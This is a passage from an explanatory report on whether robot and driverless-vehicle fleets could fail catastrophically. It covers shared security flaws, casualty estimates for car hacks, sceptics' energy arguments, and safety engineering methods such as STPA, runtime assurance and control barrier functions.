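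Mixed fleets protect against a shared flaw, but they also have drawbacks. In the story, the car that saves everyone is a bad one that is known to hit pedestrians, so the city has presumably had ordinary accidents because of it. Different systems can also interact badly, and variety gives engineers more combinations to worry about. Feldman and colleagues compare their stampede to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes, but Scharre suggests that unexpected interactions between competing firms' trading programs may have made that crash worse.

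### One weakness in every robot

An attacker can choose not only the moment to strike but also, if every robot has the same weakness, the number of robots.

In 2025, security researchers found that robots from the Chinese maker Unitree shared a built-in secret key, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Someone who learned the key from one robot could use it to take over others. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as a built-in cryptographic key in *CVE-2025-60250* (2025). In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), Sabouri adds that an attack could spread from robot to robot by short-range radio. He contrasts Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which gives each of its Spot robots its own key, so someone who steals one key cannot simply reuse it on the other robots.

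Unitree said within days that it had completed most of the fixes, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. The company has had other security problems. In April 2025, it said hackers had obtained the management key to a cloud service and used it to alter data and programs on customers' machines, but that its newer models were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a February notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a weakness in the protection of software updates that appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products. Nobody had publicly shown how to use it to install a tampered update without the owner's knowledge.

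These cases are good evidence that a whole product line can share a weakness, but much weaker evidence that an attack could kill many people. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at three metres a second has about 225 joules of energy, enough to injure someone severely. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has roughly 600 times as much.

The best-known estimate of deaths from such an attack is therefore about cars. In *Kill Switch* (2019), the US consumer group Consumer Watchdog, working with anonymous car industry engineers, warned that a rush-hour attack on internet-connected cars could kill about 3,000 people. These cars had human drivers, but their computers could override the brakes and in some cases the steering. The attacker would infect the cars over weeks or months, then disable their brakes and airbags all at once.

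The group started with three million cars, roughly what a leading maker sells in the US in a year. Its stated assumptions lead to the following result:

| Step | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Cars from one maker and model year | – | 3,000,000 |
| Infected cars | 80% | 2,400,000 |
| Infected cars on the road at rush hour | 7% | 168,000 |
| Cars in a collision | 80% | 134,400 |
| Deaths | 1 per 200 collisions | about 670 |

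That is one death for every 4,500 cars, which is too low a rate to produce 3,000 deaths. To reach that figure, Consumer Watchdog assumed that the rate could rise to one death per 1,000 cars because the airbags would not work, the attacker would be trying to kill people, and ambulances would be overwhelmed. These reasons are plausible, but the group did not calculate how much they would raise the rate. The assumed increase accounts for more than three quarters of the 3,000 deaths.

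The estimate of 670 deaths is uncertain too. The share of cars on the road comes from a travel survey and the death rate from crash statistics, but both 80% figures are guesses. If the attacker infected 10% of the cars instead of 80%, the same method would give 84 deaths. The method also counts a crash between two infected cars twice. But losing the brakes at speed is probably deadlier than the average collision, since many collisions are minor.

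The estimate is best understood as the number of people a successful attack could kill, which is dozens, hundreds or possibly thousands. It does not include the probability of an attack. Consumer Watchdog acknowledged that most hackers want money, which they usually can't get by crashing cars, and that the car hacks it described were harmless demonstrations. It thought the likely attackers were terrorists and hostile states, and compared protecting against an attack to insuring a house against fire.

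Driverless taxis have no driver to resist the attacker, but their fleets are much smaller. If a fleet of 3,000 taxis were all on the road, the group's original assumptions would give about 10 deaths, and its more pessimistic death rate would give about 43. An attacker who could steer the taxis into crowds might kill many more. That would be a catastrophe, so the security argument applies to driverless vehicles. For today's small walking robots, the more realistic danger is a large number of injuries.

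### Cheap now, expensive later

Finally, supporters of precaution think designers should protect robots against shared failures before the fleets grow, because designers will eventually want that protection if the other three arguments have any merit.

Their main evidence again comes from cars. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet from miles away. Its maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw in the entertainment system that had let them in. Consumer Watchdog believes the recall left a deeper flaw untouched, the entertainment system's connection to the engine and brakes. A year later, Miller and Valasek demonstrated more attacks on the same Jeep, which had been repaired.

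The group wanted carmakers to remove any electronic connection between the parts of a car that go online and the parts that control its movement. It estimated that new designs would take four to five years to reach showrooms and about 18 years to reach half the cars on the road. Cars with a flaw in their basic layout can therefore stay in use for decades after the flaw is discovered.

Makers also have reasons to delay security work. It takes engineers away from features that customers notice, and an attack would probably hit only one make. Consumer Watchdog argued that because no maker had even a fifth of the US market, each could expect the first attack to hit a competitor, after which the government would impose the same rules on everyone. This is one of several theories the group offered about makers' motives, and it would explain why a whole industry might leave a known problem alone.

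There is less evidence that early protection is cheap. Consumer Watchdog priced only one measure, a switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. It put the cost at 50 cents or less per car, or at most $8.5 million a year for the 17 million cars sold in the US. But the group said the switch would be most useful for getting traffic moving again after an attack. It gave no price for separating the systems, which would do more to prevent an attack.

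Separation would also prevent makers from updating safety-critical software over the internet. Consumer Watchdog thought mechanics should install those updates anyway, but this would slow urgent repairs. Makers can often fix software quickly in robots already in use, as Unitree said it was doing. The case for acting early is much stronger for wiring, brakes and physical stops, which a software update can't add.

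The case for acting now also depends on how long the robots last. Cars often stay on the road for 20 years, but if owners replace humanoids every three or four, a better design will spread quickly. Designers who act early may also guess wrong, because nobody has yet seen how large numbers of home robots fail. A detailed rule written today could require makers to guard against the wrong thing.

A humanoid or a driverless truck has to carry most of its protection with it, so engineers should make room for that protection while they are still designing the machine. Timing matters little for factory arms, because a plant can put a fence around an old arm at any time.

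## Why do some roboticists say today's robots pose no credible threat of this kind?

Some roboticists think today's robots cannot cause mass casualties by malfunctioning, because most are too weak, too slow or too firmly bolted down to hurt more than one or two people. The best-known statements of this view date from 2014 onwards, and most were replies to warnings that intelligent machines would turn on humanity. Only part of what these roboticists wrote applies here, because an uprising is a different danger from a malfunction.

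Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), saying that machines had no intentions and that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. But a malfunction can kill people without any intentions, as when a truck's brakes fail. Brooks also described how ordinary robots deal with trouble. A Roomba has three separate ways of detecting a stair and turns away from it. Baxter, a factory robot from his later company, detects unexpected force on its arms, and it stops and backs off when it bumps into someone. Malfunctions in machines this gentle will usually be minor.

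### Short reach and little energy

Ruth Aylett and Patricia Vargas wrote the book *Living with Robots* (2021) to reassure anxious readers. In *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*, they point out that factory arms stay in one spot and do one specialised job. They say 90% of the cost of a robotic factory goes into making the surroundings predictable enough for the arms to work. As Rachman and colleagues note, most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines of this kind, and these far outnumber humanoids.

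A walking robot can go wherever people go, so the argument that humanoids pose no credible threat depends on how much energy they have. A falling robot releases energy equal to *m* × *g* × *h*, where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, that is about 600 joules. A vehicle moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy of ½ × *m* × *v*².

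| Machine | Energy (joules) | Compared with the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg humanoid toppling over | 600 | 1 |
| Two-tonne car at 50 km/h | 190,000 | about 300 times |
| 36-tonne truck at 100 km/h | 14 million | about 23,000 times |

The best reason to think that a single humanoid can injure somebody beside it but not a crowd is that it loses its energy when it falls. A toppling humanoid has about 600 joules, as much as a 6 kg weight gains by falling ten metres, so it could kill the person it lands on, but it then has no energy left to hurt anyone else. By contrast, if the car in the table hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, it slows only to about 48 km/h and can hit the next person almost as hard.

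In 2015, Gill Pratt was finishing his time running the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for rescue robots held by the Pentagon's research agency. He said in Defense One's *Here's What The Military's Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015) that he did not worry about a loose robot doing physical damage. The contest's robots had very little power, and he thought malware could not make them dangerous. He was more afraid that an intruder could use their cameras and microphones to spy, as with a phone.

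### Robots that fall over and stop

The sceptics' most popular evidence comes from Pratt's contest. In June 2015, about two dozen robots had an hour each to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. A video of them falling over spread widely. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, remarked that some of the most advanced rescue robots in the world could not manage a doorknob.

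Nick Dalton, a computing lecturer at the Open University, argued that anyone fleeing a robot could shut the door and wait for it to crash. In his essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, he wrote that all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a parked car that had no door. He also cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought computers had become far more powerful but hardly more reliable in 40 years. Aylett and Vargas add that real robots fall downstairs, walk into walls and run out of battery after an hour or two.

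Dalton slightly understated the winner's performance when he said it had completed only eight of nine tasks. Thielman (2015), in *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, quotes Pratt as saying that three teams scored all eight available points. However, people in a garage across the fairground were still making the important decisions for the robots.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who watched the contest, thought the falls were misleading and advised people to look at the trend. In Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015), he compared the finals with the trials 18 months earlier, when the robots had needed much more remote control and had worn tethers to catch them. One robot in the finals got up by itself after a fall.

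A bigger problem with the argument from breakdowns is that unreliability is reassuring only in machines that become harmless when they fail. A robot chasing someone through a house has to keep working to hurt them, but a truck on a motorway can hurt people if it stops working. Failure makes a vacuum cleaner harmless and a slow warehouse cart nearly so. It is much less safe in a driverless taxi, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed, and not quite safe in a walking robot, which may topple.

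A short battery life doesn't offer much protection. A two-hour charge would limit a robot that was hunting people, but most malfunctions are over in seconds.

### Why Brooks keeps three metres away

Brooks has become more worried about humanoids since 2014, though about a different danger. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

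People store energy in their tendons at each step and get it back at the next. Current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful electric motors. When a robot starts to tip, its motors add energy to correct it, and its legs then shed the excess by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs have nothing to push against, so they whip through the air and hit anyone in the way. The 600 joules in the table therefore understate the danger.

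Brooks thinks many people overlook how physical systems scale when they feel safe next to a half-size humanoid and assume that the full-size version will soon be just as safe. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, so he concludes that the motors have to put in eight times as much energy. A simple fall releases 16 times as much energy, because eight times the mass drops twice as far. A half-size copy of the 70 kg humanoid would weigh just under 9 kg and release only about 40 joules when it toppled.

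Brooks suspects that real robots scale worse than this. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold when the mass grows eightfold. A robot twice the size therefore needs proportionally thicker legs, which add still more mass.

The three-metre distance is a sensible rule of thumb. A robot 1.8 metres tall reaches about its own height when it falls flat, which leaves a little over a metre for a stumble or a flailing limb. Brooks notes that makers' videos rarely show anyone close to a walking humanoid without a big table in between. He once stood too near when Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, fell over, and he wrote that he had not dared go near a walking one since. His current company sells warehouse robots on wheels, which gives him a commercial reason to criticise legs but doesn't change the distance calculation.

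His warning fits the sceptics' view quite well, because the person in danger is whoever is standing nearby. It also leads to their last argument, that worrying about imaginary disasters takes effort away from preventing ordinary injuries. An engineer who spends a year on a scenario that never happens could have spent it preventing maintenance accidents.

There is little sign of this in research on humanoid safety, which already concentrates on collisions and falls, but it would be a serious problem if it were happening.

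Not all sceptics rank the dangers this way. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, collected the views of five. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on people. But he thought worries about trading programs crashing the economy, or power grids overreacting and blacking out large areas, should play a central role in how people develop AI. Both examples are failures of large automated systems, so his position is closer to the case for precaution than it first appears. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought people would be very proactive about how they used AI and so did not expect them to lose control of it, which means his confidence depends on people taking precautions.

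### What has changed since 2015

Some of the limits that reassured people in 2015 have gone, most obviously speed. The contest's robots sometimes took one step a minute. In April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (ABC News, *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record*, 2026). The human record is about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot needed more than two hours and 40 minutes (Daily Sabah, *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race*, 2026). The robots also needed less help. Nearly half of the 2026 entrants ran without remote control (Nation Thailand, *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race*, 2026), whereas most of the previous year's failed to finish.

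The winner averaged about seven metres a second, so humanoids are no longer slow. A 70 kg robot at that speed carries roughly 1,700 joules, which is almost three times as much as it releases by toppling over, but still less than 1% of the car's energy. Humanoids also aren't very dependable, since one robot in the race fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier.

Endurance has improved unevenly. In October 2026, the American company Figure announced that one of its humanoids had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) adds that the robot was attached to a power cable. Blake's *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (2026) reports that unplugged humanoids still run for only two to four hours, not much longer than the hour or two that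 Aylett and Vargas mentioned.

Robots have also become more skilful, though their hands still fail regularly. Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, on jobs such as tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. A 44% failure rate is far too high for dependable household help, but robots this capable are well past the stage when a door they couldn't open was the main defence against them.

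The price has fallen too. Pratt said in 2015 that the prototypes cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, and that reducing that cost was the next big challenge. Blake puts the manufacturing cost of an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000.

This has made humanoids much more common. Makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, according to TechNode's *China’s AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The firm's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

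These figures are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other counts for the first half of the year. One research firm counted 19,100 shipments worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of 82,000 for the whole year, which looks too high by Counterpoint's count because makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the final quarter. Still, makers now ship humanoids in the thousands, far more than a handful of laboratory prototypes.

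Most new humanoid robots also now come from two Chinese companies. Counterpoint puts AgiBot's share of the market at 43% in the first half of 2026 and Unitree's at 31%. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This concentration matters because the argument for precaution is mainly about identical machines failing together.

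The argument that a humanoid can only hurt the person beside it is incomplete once there are tens of thousands of them, because one fault could affect many at once. Suppose a bad update made 20,000 humanoids fall at the same moment. If one in ten had a person within reach, and each of those people had a one-in-a-hundred chance of grave injury, the expected toll would be 20 grave injuries. That would count as a catastrophic failure, even though each robot had hurt at most one person. The real figure for AgiBot would probably be lower. Its three product lines may not share the same software, and many of its robots are presumably switched off or in storage. Small models are also popular, and they fall with much less energy.

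Where the robots work is also changing. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in that period. Brooks predicted that nobody would certify walking humanoids for spaces shared with people until they were much safer. Makers are working on safety. Agility, for example, plans to launch a new Digit with extra safety features in 2027, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*.

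Experts' expectations have changed just as fast. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime, and two years ago perhaps in ten years. Now he thinks it will take five to ten years. A safety argument that relies on robots being rare or clumsy therefore needs rechecking every year or so.

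### Vehicles, cargo and weapons

The sceptics are still right about most arms, small mobile robots and single humanoids because these machines have limited reach and energy, which have changed much less than their speed, price or numbers. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for vehicles, since a driverless car has hundreds of times the energy of a falling humanoid and can travel to a crowd.

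Even a robot whose own movement carries little energy can do great harm if it releases energy stored nearby, such as in fuel. One litre of petrol holds more than 30 million joules, over twice the energy of the truck in the table, and a tanker carries thousands of litres. The release of stored energy is the main exception for both arms and home humanoids.

Most of the sceptics accept some exceptions. Pratt looked forward to robots that would learn from one another through the internet. If one household robot learned that a certain jar held oil and belonged next to the vinegar, he told the *Guardian*, every other robot would know it too. But he told *Defense One* that malware would spread in the same way, that this could be "awful", and that DARPA had looked at ways to keep systems from all being the same. His reassurance was about laboratory prototypes. He thought deployment was many years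 off and that engineers would have to sort out network security on the way. Companies have since sold thousands of humanoids, and the shared key in Unitree's robots suggests that they were sold before their network security was sorted out.

There is hardly any disagreement about weapons. Aylett and Vargas call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat" and cite drones that decide for themselves who is a terrorist. Pratt opposed a ban on developing autonomous weapons, and thought such weapons might one day prevent some of the mistakes that frightened soldiers make. But he wanted people to make the decision to fire whenever they had time, because a machine's mistake could make a military situation much worse.

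He made an exception for systems that must react faster than a person can, such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It fires only at objects he considered too small and fast to carry anyone. He said the software for detecting targets must never make an error, a standard the Patriot missile system did not meet in 2003.

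## How are robots built so that one fault does not become a disaster?

Engineers usually begin by working out what could go wrong. They then give the robot a simple safety channel that can stop it, make sure that stopping doesn't itself hurt anyone, and try to keep one fault from affecting the whole fleet. Each measure has drawbacks, and a few create new dangers.

### Finding the dangers first

In failure-mode analysis, engineers list a robot's parts, such as its motors, sensors and cables, ask how each could fail, and work out what would happen next. A fault tree instead works backward from an accident. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes it as a top-down search for combinations of faults that could cause one unwanted event. For a robot to crush a worker, for example, the worker must be within reach and the robot must move. The movement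 has its own possible causes, such as a slipping brake or a stray command. If engineers know how likely each cause is, they can estimate how likely the accident is.

Both methods suit parts that wear out at a known rate, but they often miss accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. When the legs unfolded, the landing sensors gave a brief false signal. Such signals were normal, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

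Leveson and Thomas teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Negri, who heads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, applies STPA to an example warehouse robot. The robot carries stock at up to two metres a second among people who work there around the clock.

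The first step is to list the losses to prevent. Negri names an injured or dead worker, damaged equipment and lost working time. He then identifies hazards that could lead to them, such as a robot moving fast near a person, and turns each into a rule. For example, the robot must slow to 1 m/s within two metres of a person and to 0.5 m/s within one metre.

Next, the engineers draw a diagram of what controls the robot and what information comes back. In Negri's baseline design, a human operator supervises the navigation software, which controls the wheels. The diagram makes three gaps obvious. The operator receives only periodic logs, the robot can only carry on or make an emergency stop, and nobody can tell whether a safety command has arrived.

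The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, list the four possibilities, and Negri's analysis has an example of each:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The robot gets no stop command although a person is within its braking distance |
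| It causes harm when given | The vision system passes on a confident but wrong description of an unfamiliar scene |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot stays stopped because the software has misclassified an object |

Finally, the engineers look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur. Most of the following examples involve no failed part. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, just as someone walks into the blind spot. In another, a gradual change in the warehouse lighting cuts the vision system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm. Radio interference can also block an emergency stop command. And if 50 robots run in a system designed for 20, the delay before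 a robot reacts could grow from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so at full speed it would travel 36 centimetres before braking instead of four.

Negri proposes a supervisor program that watches for such problems and can slow the robot as well as stop it. His scenarios are hypothetical, the performance figures are targets, and Amazon had not scheduled the ten-robot pilot when he presented the work in March 2026.

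Some of the targets are also rather loose. The robot has to detect hazards in 98% of 50,000 test scenarios, so it could miss 1,000. If its vision becomes unreliable, it has two seconds to slow down and could travel almost four metres in that time. The targets also allow just under 2% of the supervisor's interventions to create a new hazard. If each of 1,000 robots needed ten interventions a day, that would allow almost 200 new hazards daily. Amazon may find these targets tolerable because a warehouse robot can hurt only one or two people at a time, but they would be far too loose for a driverless tanker.

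STPA takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. They use a language model to draft these lists, which an engineer then has to check. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, has since proposed a more formal way to build the scenarios, partly because beginners can get stuck at this step (*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, 2025).

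STPA can produce useful results within months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though these affected online services, not robots. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook and so are not neutral, report that the method has found more causes than older methods, at lower cost, in every comparison.

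Learned controllers are harder to analyse. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA's steps fit engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. STPA also considers the worst case and doesn't estimate probabilities, so engineers still have to decide which of the 320 scenarios to spend money on.

### A simple channel that can stop the machine

Most robots need a way to stop that doesn't depend on the software that drives them. Engineers therefore add a small, separate computer that can apply the brakes or cut the power, whatever the learned controller commands. This computer performs only a few functions, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network with millions of parameters.

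Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added safety systems to its humanoid, Digit, in stages. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication failed. The company later put a safety computer on board that could intervene if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. Even then, Agility kept all its deployed robots behind barriers.

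A common job for the safety channel is to monitor speed and distance. The robot must begin to stop while there is still room, so the minimum distance from a person is roughly

*S* = *w*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *b* + *c*

Here *w* is the person's walking speed, *r* is the robot's reaction time, *s* is the time the robot takes to brake to a halt, *v* is the robot's speed, *b* is its braking distance and *c* is a margin for sensor error. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in one second over one metre. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and the margin is 20 centimetres, the robot needs about 3.2 metres. The person covers more than half of that distance. Keeping this distance reduces the work a robot can do, because in a busy aisle it will spend much of its day slowing down.

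Force limits instead make contact mild enough to tolerate. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists limits on force, pressure and energy. Engineers can meet them with lighter arms, soft padding and lower speeds. Speed matters most, since halving it cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. But a robot that meets these limits can't do heavy work quickly, and it can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

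A force limit can't detect every dangerous touch. A metal gripper usually does no harm when it touches one terminal of a battery, but it can cause a short circuit if it bridges both. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) addresses this by putting a separate filter around a learned controller. The filter uses the geometry of the work area to decide when to intervene. Wider margins make such a filter safer but interrupt more useful work.

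Engineers sort stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. This is simple and doesn't rely on software, but the machine may coast or collapse. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on. The robot can then hold its position and restart quickly, but a fault could set it moving again.

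### Overriding a learned controller

Sometimes a robot should steer around a person or land instead of braking, and runtime assurance allows for this. In the usual design, called Simplex, a monitor checks a learned controller while it runs the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists two other parts: a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching to it.

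The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Engineers therefore calculate the situations from which the robot is certain to recover under the safe controller. If they calculate too cautiously, the monitor switches when nothing is wrong and the robot gets less done.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this drawback by giving the robot several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. In simulations and on a physical robot following a path, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. The result is encouraging, but following a path is much easier than driving through a crowd.

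This design is attractive mainly because makers can update the learned controller without proving the robot's safety again. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified. One condition is that the learned controller can reach the motors only through the check.

The check must also remain reliable when the controller makes repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and every action the controller proposes is unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of *k* proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for 50. Many learned controllers propose several actions or try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues' solution is to work out the whole set of safe actions before looking at any proposal, so that further tries add no risk.

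Small risks still add up over time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. Even with a perfect safe controller, Wan and colleagues' method could guarantee a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation during the shift only if the check's error rate averaged less than about 1 in 290 million per decision. The true risk may be lower than the calculated one, but engineers couldn't rely on that.

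No safety check can fully make up for poor sensors. Suppose a cardboard box and a crouching child look exactly alike to a car's sensors. If the car almost never drives on when the object is a child, it will almost always stop when it is a box. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that when two situations look the same but need different actions, the chance of an unsafe approval and the chance of needless caution must add up to at least 100%.

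A filter also protects only against the dangers its designers specified. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most filters for vehicles check for collisions and similar immediate dangers, but not whether the route makes sense. Such a filter would not stop a fleet from following a route into a wildfire. The paper proposes checking high-level commands too, for example to keep a vehicle out of restricted areas.

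Some researchers want filters that can learn new rules. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies one that takes safety instructions in ordinary language and switches to a cautious learned controller when an action might break them. This could be very useful in homes, where nobody can program every danger in advance. But the filter is then another neural network, so engineers lose much of the benefit of a simple part they can verify.

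### Braking in time

Many filters use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. Engineers first write down how the robot moves:

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

In this equation, *x* is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and *ẋ* is the rate at which it changes. *u* is the command, such as an acceleration. *f*(*x*) is how the state would change without any command, and *g*(*x*) describes how the command affects the state.

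They then choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. A command is acceptable if

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command. *α* is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and rises as *h* rises. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives a common choice, *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant. So *h* may fall quickly while the robot is far from danger, but only slowly when it is close, and not at all at the edge. For *h* to count as a barrier function, at least one command must meet the condition in every safe state.

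In *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023), the filter leaves the desired command unchanged if it already meets the condition, and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and must stop at least half a metre away. Its distance from the wall is *d*, its speed is *v*, and its maximum braking, *a*, is 2 m/s². With the obvious choice, *h* = *d* − 0.5, the derivative *ḣ* is −*v*. The condition then doesn't contain the command, so the filter can't satisfy it by adjusting the command. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) shows the same problem for a car following another.

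The solution is to include speed in *h*. One way is to subtract the distance the robot needs to stop:

*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/2*a*

The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

For a robot moving at 2 m/s, with *γ* set to 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | *h* | What the filter allows |
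|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 3 | Speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 2 | Holding its speed |
| 2.5 m | 1 | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1.5 m | 0 | Full braking only |

At 1.5 metres, the robot needs one metre to stop and must keep the remaining half metre free. A smaller *γ* would make it brake sooner, which is more comfortable and cautious but slower.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Suppose a wet floor lowers the real braking limit to 1 m/s². If an obstacle appears 1.5 metres ahead, the robot will hit it at 1 m/s even under full braking. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) calculates how far such errors can push a vehicle past its limit. In one simulation of a car following another, a modest error in the model could leave the car up to 35 centimetres short of the required gap. Engineers can add that much to the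 margin if they know how wrong the model might be, but a patch of oil may reduce braking more than they planned for.

### Why a second channel helps less than expected

One way to make a robot's safety system more reliable is to install two safety channels instead of one. Suppose each channel fails to stop the robot 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 100 million.

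Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a power fault. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 1 in 200,000. Independent failures add only a tiny (0.95 × 0.0001)². The pair fails about 500 times as often as two fully independent channels would.

If 5% of a channel's failures also disable its duplicate, the pair is about 20 times as reliable as a single channel, so duplication is worthwhile. But a third copy would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. Reducing the proportion of shared failures from 5% to 1% would make the pair about five times as reliable.

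Leveson and Thomas give an example from the Boeing 787. The battery's maker had calculated that a cell would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove the smoke, but the same battery malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit that powered the system.

Engineers can reduce shared failures by giving the channels different sensors, power supplies and software. For instance, a camera and a laser scanner have different weaknesses, though thick dust can blind both. Separate teams may also make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification. This variety costs money and requires maintaining every version.

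Extra channels also cause more false alarms. If either of two channels can stop the robot, and each triggers a false stop once in 1,000 hours, the robot will stop needlessly about twice in 1,000 hours. In a warehouse, a false stop mostly wastes time. Engineers can prevent most false stops by installing three channels and requiring two to agree, but this makes the robot more expensive and complicated.

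### When stopping is the danger

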